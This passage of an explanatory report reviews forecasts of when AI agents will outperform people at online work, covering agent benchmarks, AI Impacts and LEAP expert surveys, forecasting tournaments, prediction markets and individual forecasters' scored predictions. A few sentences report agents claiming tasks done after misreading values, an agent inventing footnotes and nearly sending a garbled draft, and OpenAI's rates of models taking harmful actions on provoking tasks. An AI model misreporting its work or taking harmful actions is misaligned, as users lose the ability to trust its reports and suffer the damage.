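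The best models scored below 10% in April 2026. By September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. The top score rose more than fourfold in five months, which is fast, but someone would still need to check every customer record and invoice because the agent gets only 41% of them completely right.

### Everyday tasks on live websites

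In September 2026 the technology site TechRadar published Hale's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (2026). The research it covered was probably *ClawBench* (2026), which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 had covered a day earlier. ClawBench tests agents on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, in 15 areas of life. Agents have to enter information as well as read it, and the test prevents their actions from having unintended real-world effects.

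The headline figure in 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026) was 33% on ClawBench, which tests AI agents on real websites. The ClawBench paper dates from April, so that figure may describe models that were out of date by September. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, did much better on older web benchmarks than on ClawBench.

Agents did far better in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), which tested them on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They worked using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading values on the screen, and hardly any by clicking in the wrong place. Newer models and more familiar software could both help explain the 65-point difference from ClawBench,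 but these two results alone don't show how much each matters.

Personal errands seem to fall in between. *ShellBench* (2026) draws all its tasks from real users' personal requests. It covers 12 models and 53,100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra came first, according to Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026), a news report on the study. Even the best agents failed almost four tasks in ten, and 15.7% of all attempts involved a safety failure. Agents were also inconsistent, which matters to anyone who wants to hand over the same errand every week.

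### Agents in use

The number of people who sign up for consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse measures adoption, which is only loosely related to ability. Someone may happily keep an agent that fails half the time at finding restaurants, because a bad suggestion does little harm, but refuse to give a much more reliable agent access to their bank account. Employers can hold back adoption too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it left access switched off for large organisations until their administrators enabled it, so early usage there partly measured how quickly administrators acted.

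Studies that follow people as they use agents are more informative about ability, but the ones below are small. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes a three-week diary study in which eight blind people used an agent across 12 applications. The agent, running on GPT-5, succeeded at 52.5% of the commands the researchers evaluated. It misidentified parts of the screen, lost track of conditions the user had set and did not always stop when it should have. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

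In another experiment in the same article, 30 blind and partially sighted people browsed the web by conversing with an AI system. They completed more tasks with it than with screen readers, which read pages aloud. The system was a research prototype that people directed throughout. But for users whom most websites serve badly, an imperfect agent may already be better than their existing tools, and forecasts that compare agents with a typical office worker leave this out.

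People mostly step in to approve actions and check results. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to make routine assumptions itself but wait for the user on consequential decisions, and its safety checks can pause a task until the user has reviewed an action. Sehwag gave Dunham the example of a half-hour task that might take ten minutes with an agent's help and a person's review. The example is hypothetical, but it plausibly shows how an agent that often fails can still save time.

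### Why real work lags behind test scores

One explanation is that benchmarks test the wrong kinds of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that many automatically generated tests cover only simplified fragments of jobs. These tests focus on finding information and using computers, and include little work that involves dealing with other people. Management and law get little attention, even though they are highly digital.

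Even tests based on paid work leave out some of the difficulty. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects in the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already decided what the client needs and collected the files, which can be half the work in an ordinary job.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, where the model has to gather the context for itself. In a smaller version of the exercise in February 2026, AI failed every task. By October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The score includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that the models could take over 65% of the tasks.

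The effect of logins and of sites that block automated visitors is harder to measure, because success rates on live websites don't separate these failures from others. These obstacles cannot be the whole explanation, because the best reported agent still fails more than half of the tasks in AutomationBench, which uses simulated apps rather than live sites.

On tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke harmful actions, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 22.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. When an automatic reviewer checked their actions, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. The rates would be lower in normal use, where few tasks provoke harmful actions, but one mistaken payment can cost more than many successful errands save.

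Agents also often fail to notice their own mistakes. The models that Artificial Analysis tested usually reported their work as done even when they had misread a value. A user might accept that risk from an agent that scores 98%, but GPT-6 Luna scored 25% on Agents' Last Exam. Each pass costs only 55 cents to produce, but an expert would have to check about four pieces of work to find each correct one.

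## Surveys of experts

In AI Impacts' largest survey, from October 2023, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. They gave AI the same chance of doing some online tasks, such as building a payment site, by 2028, and AI can very probably build such a site already. These surveys never asked about online work as a whole, so readers have to infer a date for it from much broader or much narrower questions. Answers to the broad questions also shift by decades depending on the wording.

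### From answers to a date

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts put almost the same questions to people who publish AI research, few of whom have any training in forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 round. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues the year before, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses. The 2022 round covered only two of those venues and had 738 respondents.

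The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore tasks that inherently call for a human, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version).

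The analysts then turn each person's three points into a curve showing the probability for every year. They use the gamma distribution, in which the probability density at t years is proportional to t^(k−1)·e^(−t/θ). The number k sets the curve's shape, and θ stretches it along the time axis. They choose the k and θ that minimize the squared error between the curve and the three answers.

A respondent who gave the median answers to the 2023 fixed-probabilities question would put the chance at 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A curve with k of about 1.6 and θ of about 15.5 years fits these answers well, giving 9%, 50% and 90% at those points. It also gives a 29% chance by 2035, although the respondent gave no answer for that year.

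The last step is to average the curves, year by year. Suppose a second, more cautious respondent answers 20, 50 and 100 years, which gives a curve with about 3% for 2035. The average of the two is then 16% for that year, and it reaches 50% after about 33 years, in 2056. AI Impacts did the same with 1,714 people's answers. Its average curve reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, so the value for 2035 is roughly 30%.

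### How wording moves the date

In 2023, the two versions of the HLMI question produced different forecasts, although they should give the same curve. The median respondent who was asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while the median respondent who was asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%. When Grace and colleagues averaged the two groups separately, the first reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second after 34 years, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups.

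The gap is even larger for questions about jobs. AI Impacts asked another random group of 774 people in the same survey about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average curve reaches 50% in 2116, 69 years after the 50% date for every task.

This makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) already showed this inconsistency, with a median chance within 20 years of 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all jobs.

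Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. It may be the order of the questions. People in the jobs group first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Another possible reason is that only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

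Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, treats the questions about tasks and jobs as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. He also takes the median of the individual curves, where the original analysis took the mean. Together, these changes put the date for a 50% chance at 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and pooling two contradictory answers does not make either of them right. He has a practical reason for pooling, though, because six of the seven academic works he found that cited either date gave only the earlier one.

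The choice of curve matters much less. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match a respondent's three answers. In one case, the fitted curve turned a 90% chance after 150 years into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined result hardly changed. Disagreement between respondents is far larger than any of these technical errors. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

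The surveys give at best a loose upper limit on when machines will outperform people at online work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers "every task", including surgery and house wiring, so a consistent respondent should expect machines to outperform people online no later than the HLMI date, and probably sooner, though the answers don't show how much sooner.

### The shift after ChatGPT

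| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI barely moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, also arrived at 2060, although its looser definition required only "almost every" task. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier. The release of ChatGPT during that period seems the most likely explanation. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but this did not cause the change, because researchers from the original two gave almost exactly the same HLMI date as the rest.

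Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 it moved later. The later surveys put most tasks later than the 2016 survey did, even though they put HLMI earlier. Dates for HLMI therefore seem to reflect a general mood about AI as well as any view of the steps needed to achieve it.

The 2023 answers are now more than three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon" in the *FAQ* on its methods.

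### Milestones near online work

The surveys also covered narrower tasks, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to.

Building a payment site is one of the survey tasks closest to online work. Given a set of specifications, the AI must build the whole website, including the pages customers see, the server behind them and secure payment, with no further human help. Respondents in 2023 gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do this by 2028. They gave the same chance to downloading an openly available language model and training it further until it scores better on a chosen benchmark.

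Another task is telephone banking. The machine must serve callers as well as human operators do, without annoying them more, and must handle one-off requests such as replacing a lost card or explaining part of the bank's website. Grace and colleagues show the date only on a chart, where telephone banking falls between the payment site and fine-tuning, so its date is also about 2028.

The 2016 forecasts have had the most time to be tested. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) assessed all 32 tasks in early 2023 and judged that AI had publicly achieved ten of them. The surveyed researchers' answers implied about nine. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time.

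A harder comparison is with a forecaster who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved, but not which ten. Giving each task a 31% chance would have scored 0.21, only slightly worse than the researchers. The researchers did have some idea of the order in which tasks would be achieved, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks. Making every date 1.5 times as distant, or bringing it forward by the same factor, also worsened the score, to 0.26 or 0.27. Several of the verdicts on whether a task had been achieved are debatable, and Levermore's 90% range for the number achieved is 7 to 15.

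AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. These errors roughly cancelled out in the total, but not for online work, which consists largely of text and software.

One commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* suspected that the forecasts' good overall result was luck. In the 2022 survey, researchers predicted a wait of five years for several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months, and for at least one that AI had clearly already done. The objection is serious because each respondent estimates dates for four randomly chosen tasks, and many may know little about the state of the art outside their own areas.

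There seems to be no systematic scoring of the 2023 milestones yet. The table gives a rough grading of some from both surveys.

| Milestone | Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due |
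| Build a payment site | 2023 | By 2028 | Very probably early |
| Fine-tune a language model | 2023 | By 2028 | Early |
| Telephone banking | 2023 | About 2028 | Unclear |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | After 2047 | More than 20 years early |

The verdict on the payment site is based on how long the job would take a person. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a simple shop that hands card details to a payment company usually takes about that long to build.

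Telephone banking is harder to judge because it requires measuring callers' annoyance. The best agent reported on AutomationBench, a test based on Zapier's business workflows, completes 41% of them without an error. That would be a poor rate for a bank, but the workflows involve no callers, and many are more complicated than replacing a card.

The mathematics forecast was the furthest out. The question gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples, and work with AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The milestone also requires that the AI get no help after it is given the problem. An OpenAI model met that condition more clearly in October, when it solved other open problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

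The table may make the researchers look more cautious than they were. A forecast that a task will become feasible in 2028 can already be shown to be too cautious, but it can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2028 has passed. The fair test of the 2023 survey will come in 2033, by which time respondents expected all but six of the 39 tasks to have at least an even chance of being feasible. Still, a miss of more than 20 years on mathematics is too large to explain this way.

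### Who answers, and how carefully

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. If those most excited or worried about AI were more likely to respond, the forecast dates would be too early. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in the FAQ that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that payment attracted people with no special interest in it. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might arrive. Almost everyone who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions.

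Her team also looked up public details of 589 people who had not responded and compared them with 369 who had. Researchers in industry and those with over 1,000 citations were under-represented. People from Asia were too, and respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so correcting for that imbalance would make the forecast date slightly earlier. The comparison cannot show whether non-respondents of the same age, region and employer hold different opinions, but it makes a large bias towards early dates less likely.

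A group with a stronger prior interest in AI gave a median date for HLMI 17 years earlier than the sampled researchers did. In the survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI characterises them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate, so their enthusiasm did not obviously distort their judgement.

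Another criticism is that respondents just pick round numbers. The median answers are round: 5, 20 and 50 years in 2023, and 15, 40 and 100 years in 2016. Rounding 18 years to 20 does little harm. It would be worse if respondents said "20 years" about any distant technology, but the median wait for an even chance of HLMI halved between the two surveys, so they were not repeating a fixed figure. Rounding may have exaggerated the change, though, since people who answer in steps of ten or twenty years cannot report a small change of mind.

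Critics have made a similar point about small probabilities, arguing that "5%" may mean something far smaller. In research for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the public's estimates of extinction risk differed almost a millionfold depending on the format of the question. Grace answers that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% but wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a reasonable defence of the survey's extinction figures, but it doesn't apply to the dates. Grace accepts that those answers are inconsistent across wordings and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

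### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters every month, so the institute can track how their views change and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. On average, the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters shifted about twice as much as experts.

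The panel's definition of AGI is closer to online work than HLMI is, because it covers only non-physical tasks. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming it would happen, and experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

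Without the assumption, the chance by 2039 falls to about 20% (0.8 × 0.25), and the chance by 2050 to about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. Even so, the panel's date for non-physical work alone is later than the 2023 researchers' date for every task. This may be partly because AGI requires a commercial product and a majority vote, while HLMI only has to be feasible.

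The panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious. In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

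On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year. The experts' median forecast, 3.4 hours, was only 10% higher. Even if horizons doubled just once a year, AI would have reached it in seven weeks, by the end of June. Several stronger models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so AI has almost certainly passed the experts' median too. Some respondents may have answered before the Mythos result, but their forecasts allowed for little more than one doubling in eight months, and most of that doubling came within three weeks.

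The institute drew criticism for how it reported an earlier LEAP question. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match. The average prediction for rapid progress was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* (2025) and the accompanying report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

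A predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, also shows how doubts about the panel's accuracy could distort the answers. Suppose a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks the panel would declare it with 90% probability if it happened and 20% if it did not. The forecaster would then put the chance of the panel declaring rapid progress at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

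The institute corrected the text, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. It defended the question, arguing that it can score a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030, while people may never agree on which scenario came true. It also pointed out that the report's main findings do not depend on this question, one of 18, and titotal agrees. A sensible remedy, which titotal suggests, is to ask for the probability directly and add a separate question for scoring.

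The three scenarios also gave respondents no option below "slow", a weakness that matters more for online work. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, such as filling an online grocery basket, and can plan and book a week's family holiday. A co-author of the report replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes as well, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. But a panelist who expected agents to be good assistants by 2030 and one who expected them to fail at grocery shopping would both have had to choose "slow", so the answers cannot show how many held each view.

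## Tournaments and markets that keep score

In the winter of 2024–25, 352 people forecast how well agents would do on OSWorld, the test of general computer skills, by the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 60%, and the best system reached 72.6%. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament had done much worse on AI. The superforecasters among them gave an average chance of about 10% to four results that all occurred within three years.

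Unlike ordinary surveys, forecasting tournaments and markets set deadlines of months or a few years, fix the rules for judging the outcome in advance, and publish scores afterwards. They seldom cover anything as distant as the mid-2030s, but they show how large forecasters' errors tend to be and in which direction.

### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

The OSWorld forecasts came from a survey that AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. It recruited 421 participants, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of these largely junior AI professionals expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The questions were optional, and their topics included five benchmarks, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and public opinion. Epoch AI compared the answers with what happened.

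| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6 |
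| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0 |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, after about a third of the participants had answered. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), o3's reported score of 24% was already higher than the median early forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered later overreacted and forecast slightly too much progress. The combined median fell between the two groups' medians.

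Out-of-date starting figures help explain the two largest underestimates. AI Digest told participants that the best Cybench score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. Some participants also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well below the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

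It is surprising that a group that expected such fast progress underestimated revenue by almost half. People who follow AI often say that it becomes impressive faster than it becomes useful, and revenue is the only item in the table that measures what customers will pay for. But revenue is poor evidence about online tasks in particular, because the companies also sell chatbots and coding tools.

About a third of the participants also gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the result. The result fell within 85.8% of these ranges for OSWorld and 57.7% for revenue. The OSWorld share may be based on an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI still gives in the same appendix. Neither share alone shows how well calibrated the participants were, because they were all forecasting the same number on each question and their ranges tended to be right or wrong together. The average over all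 seven questions is about 77%, so the participants were only slightly overconfident.

Forecasters who expected high OSWorld scores mostly saw the tasks as engineering problems that developers would solve with enough time and effort. Those who expected low scores pointed out that the test required models to understand images as well as text, which language models did badly. Epoch AI thinks this worry was overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. Few people knew that at the time.

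### How the OSWorld result changed

Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, about six points above the median forecast, and later corrected it to 72.6%, almost thirteen points above. More importantly, the correction changed whether agents had outperformed people by the end of 2025. OSWorld's human testers had completed 72.4% of the tasks, so agents finished the year ahead by less than one task rather than clearly behind.

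Epoch AI gives no reason for the correction, but comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a market on the same question, suggest that AI Digest may at first have missed a higher score outside the default view of OSWorld's leaderboard. That view showed only one category of system, while the rules allowed any AI system that cost no more than a person's wages for the same work.

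Traders had to work out whether the higher score was allowed. The rules banned running a system several times and counting its best attempt, because OSWorld's human testers apparently had one try each and could not see the scoring program. One trader looked into a system that explored ten branches during a task and decided that it complied, because it chose between them without seeing any scores, much as a person thinks through several options before acting.

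Traders also argued about whether scores on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the test, counted. The developers had stopped reporting new scores on the original. Eli Lifland, who ruled on the survey's results, wrote at the time that he would use scores on the original, estimating them if necessary, or cancel the question. Traders later concluded that scores on the corrected version did count. The choice could easily have mattered. One trader noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 27% on the original and 36% on the corrected version, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to 31%.

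The market resolved on 17 January 2026 to the 70–80% band, which traders had last given an 83% chance. If the earlier figure of 66.3% had been used, people who had bet on the next band down would have won. Lifland had both judged the results and entered his own forecasts, so he kept his name off the leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

A company can also make a question unanswerable by changing its definitions. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its published risk rating for its models in each of four areas, including their ability to persuade people. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system and dropped persuasion from it, so the persuasion question has no answer.

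### A dozen forecasters and a hundred traders

Metaculus ran the same questions for its own users, but very few of them answered. In June 2025, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had 11 forecasters and a median of 72.3%, with the middle half of the probability between 63% and 82%. The median had been 70.8% in February. The June median was within 0.3 percentage points of the actual result, 72.6%, but as of August 2026 Metaculus had not resolved the question and showed only a final estimate of 71.9%.

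These forecasters had one clear advantage over AI Digest's participants, because OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for using websites, a few days after the survey closed. Anyone forecasting in February could take it into account. They did less well on the other questions. In February 2025, the Metaculus medians were 70.3% for Cybench, closer than the survey's, and 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, slightly further off. The median for revenue was $16.3 billion, with almost the same error as the survey's. With about ten people per question, one near-perfect answer could easily be due to chance.

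A second Manifold question, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, came closer to the claim that agents outperform people at online work. It concerned a prediction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that, before 2026, AI models would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. The question's creator promised to judge this by inviting people to propose tasks that AI could not do. Manifold users counted as typical white-collar workers unless they had a skill that no more than one in ten of them would share.

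Users spent much of the discussion on what counted as a "computer task". The author decided that arranging a meeting by email and finding data on death rates in Cambodia would count, but making a video call while pretending to be in the office would not. One user suggested a task from his own work, adding automatic saving to a table's filters, which had taken him five or ten minutes because he knew the company's code. The author agreed that it would count.

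Traders put the chance of a "yes" at 25% in January 2025 and 14% that August, and the question's author resolved it as "no" on 17 January 2026. The Brier scores were 0.06 and 0.02, both good. One trader wrote before the ruling that the models did not seem close.

On the same day, one Manifold question resolved based on a score just above OSWorld's human baseline, and another based on the judgement that AI could not match office workers at ten-minute computer tasks. These rulings are compatible because OSWorld measures an average success rate, while a single counterexample was enough to defeat Ngo's claim. The claim would have failed even if a system had completed 99% of all ten-minute tasks.

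AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and stopped taking answers on 25 January. The questions resolve at the end of December, so nobody can score most of them yet. One is about how quickly models' time horizons on software tasks will double during the year. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders in March put the chance of a doubling time under four months at 53%, compared with an actual doubling time of a little over six months from 2019 to 2025.

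### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts with short deadlines can still be poor. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

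Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the chances they had given to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Specialists, % | Superforecasters, % |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
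| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. Four such misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four unrelated ones would be. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so someone who misjudged that would have got them all wrong. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

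The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So the participants did not underestimate new technology in general. They may have found software harder to judge than industrial plants because companies can improve and release it within months, but four results are too few to show this.

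Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. But individual participants did no better on average than a formula that extended the existing trend, and the evidence does not show that the median did better than the formula either. The institute's explanation is that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such a formula can predict well.

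### Dated predictions by individuals

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the automation of remote jobs was about 2036. She has also made many short-term predictions and scored them publicly on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, although she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she expected to be $17 billion.

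In January 2026 she listed ten tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August she reviewed the list with a lot of help from the AI models Fable, from Anthropic, and Sol, from OpenAI.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
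|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising | A child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done in spirit |
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old plays it | Done | Slay the Spire 2, at the level of a top player | Not yet |
| Designing games | A passable visual novel | Probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not yet |
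| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Nearly | A film of festival standard | Not yet |

The party is the list's best test of online work. The agent must find a date that suits the guests of honour, write the invitation, track the replies, and order food, a cake and decorations while keeping to a budget and everyone's dietary restrictions. Almost all of this happens through email and shops' websites. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that every component seems to exist, but nobody seems to be doing it. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, Sol thought it probably had not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. An agent may be able to do it only with more setup and at a higher cost than most parents would accept.

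She was much surer that AI had not yet planned an entire wedding, which requires going back and forth with caterers, photographers and other suppliers. She argued that there is so much money in weddings that she would have heard about the first one planned entirely by AI.

Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Most of the surprise came from mathematics, while progress in organising was roughly on schedule. She also pointed out that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. A forecaster who used AI's pace in mathematics to predict its progress in online work would probably overestimate that progress.

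Her forecast for software tasks was too cautious. In January she expected the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate to be 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the record when she made the forecast. In Planned Obsolescence she then raised her guess to over 100 hours. That guess may be impossible to score, because METR's test set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could already do 14 of them at least some of the time.

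A writer at Epoch AI gave AI an even chance of being able, by mid-2028, to move a finished article to Substack and Epoch's website. The job takes him about two hours, most of it tedious. Before making the forecast, he tried agents on it in early 2026. Claude, working in his browser, could not copy the whole text at once and resorted to reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text correctly but invented the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled draft to more than ten thousand subscribers.

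The forecast counts as fulfilled when an agent's first attempt is good enough for the forecaster to use. This is a realistic standard, but he judges the result himself. He expected AI to be able to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model sooner, with a 50% chance by late 2027, even though that job looks much harder. Agents had been better at writing code than at operating other people's web pages, so he did not assume that tasks that are easy for people would be easy for agents.

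Some annual predictions come without probabilities. The *State of AI Report*, which an investor publishes, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct and 13 as partly correct (State of AI Report, *AI predictions for 2027*, 2026). One incorrect prediction was that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents. Readers can learn little about the quality of the forecasts from the 48% success rate, because without probabilities they can't tell how likely each prediction was thought to be.

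### From one year to ten

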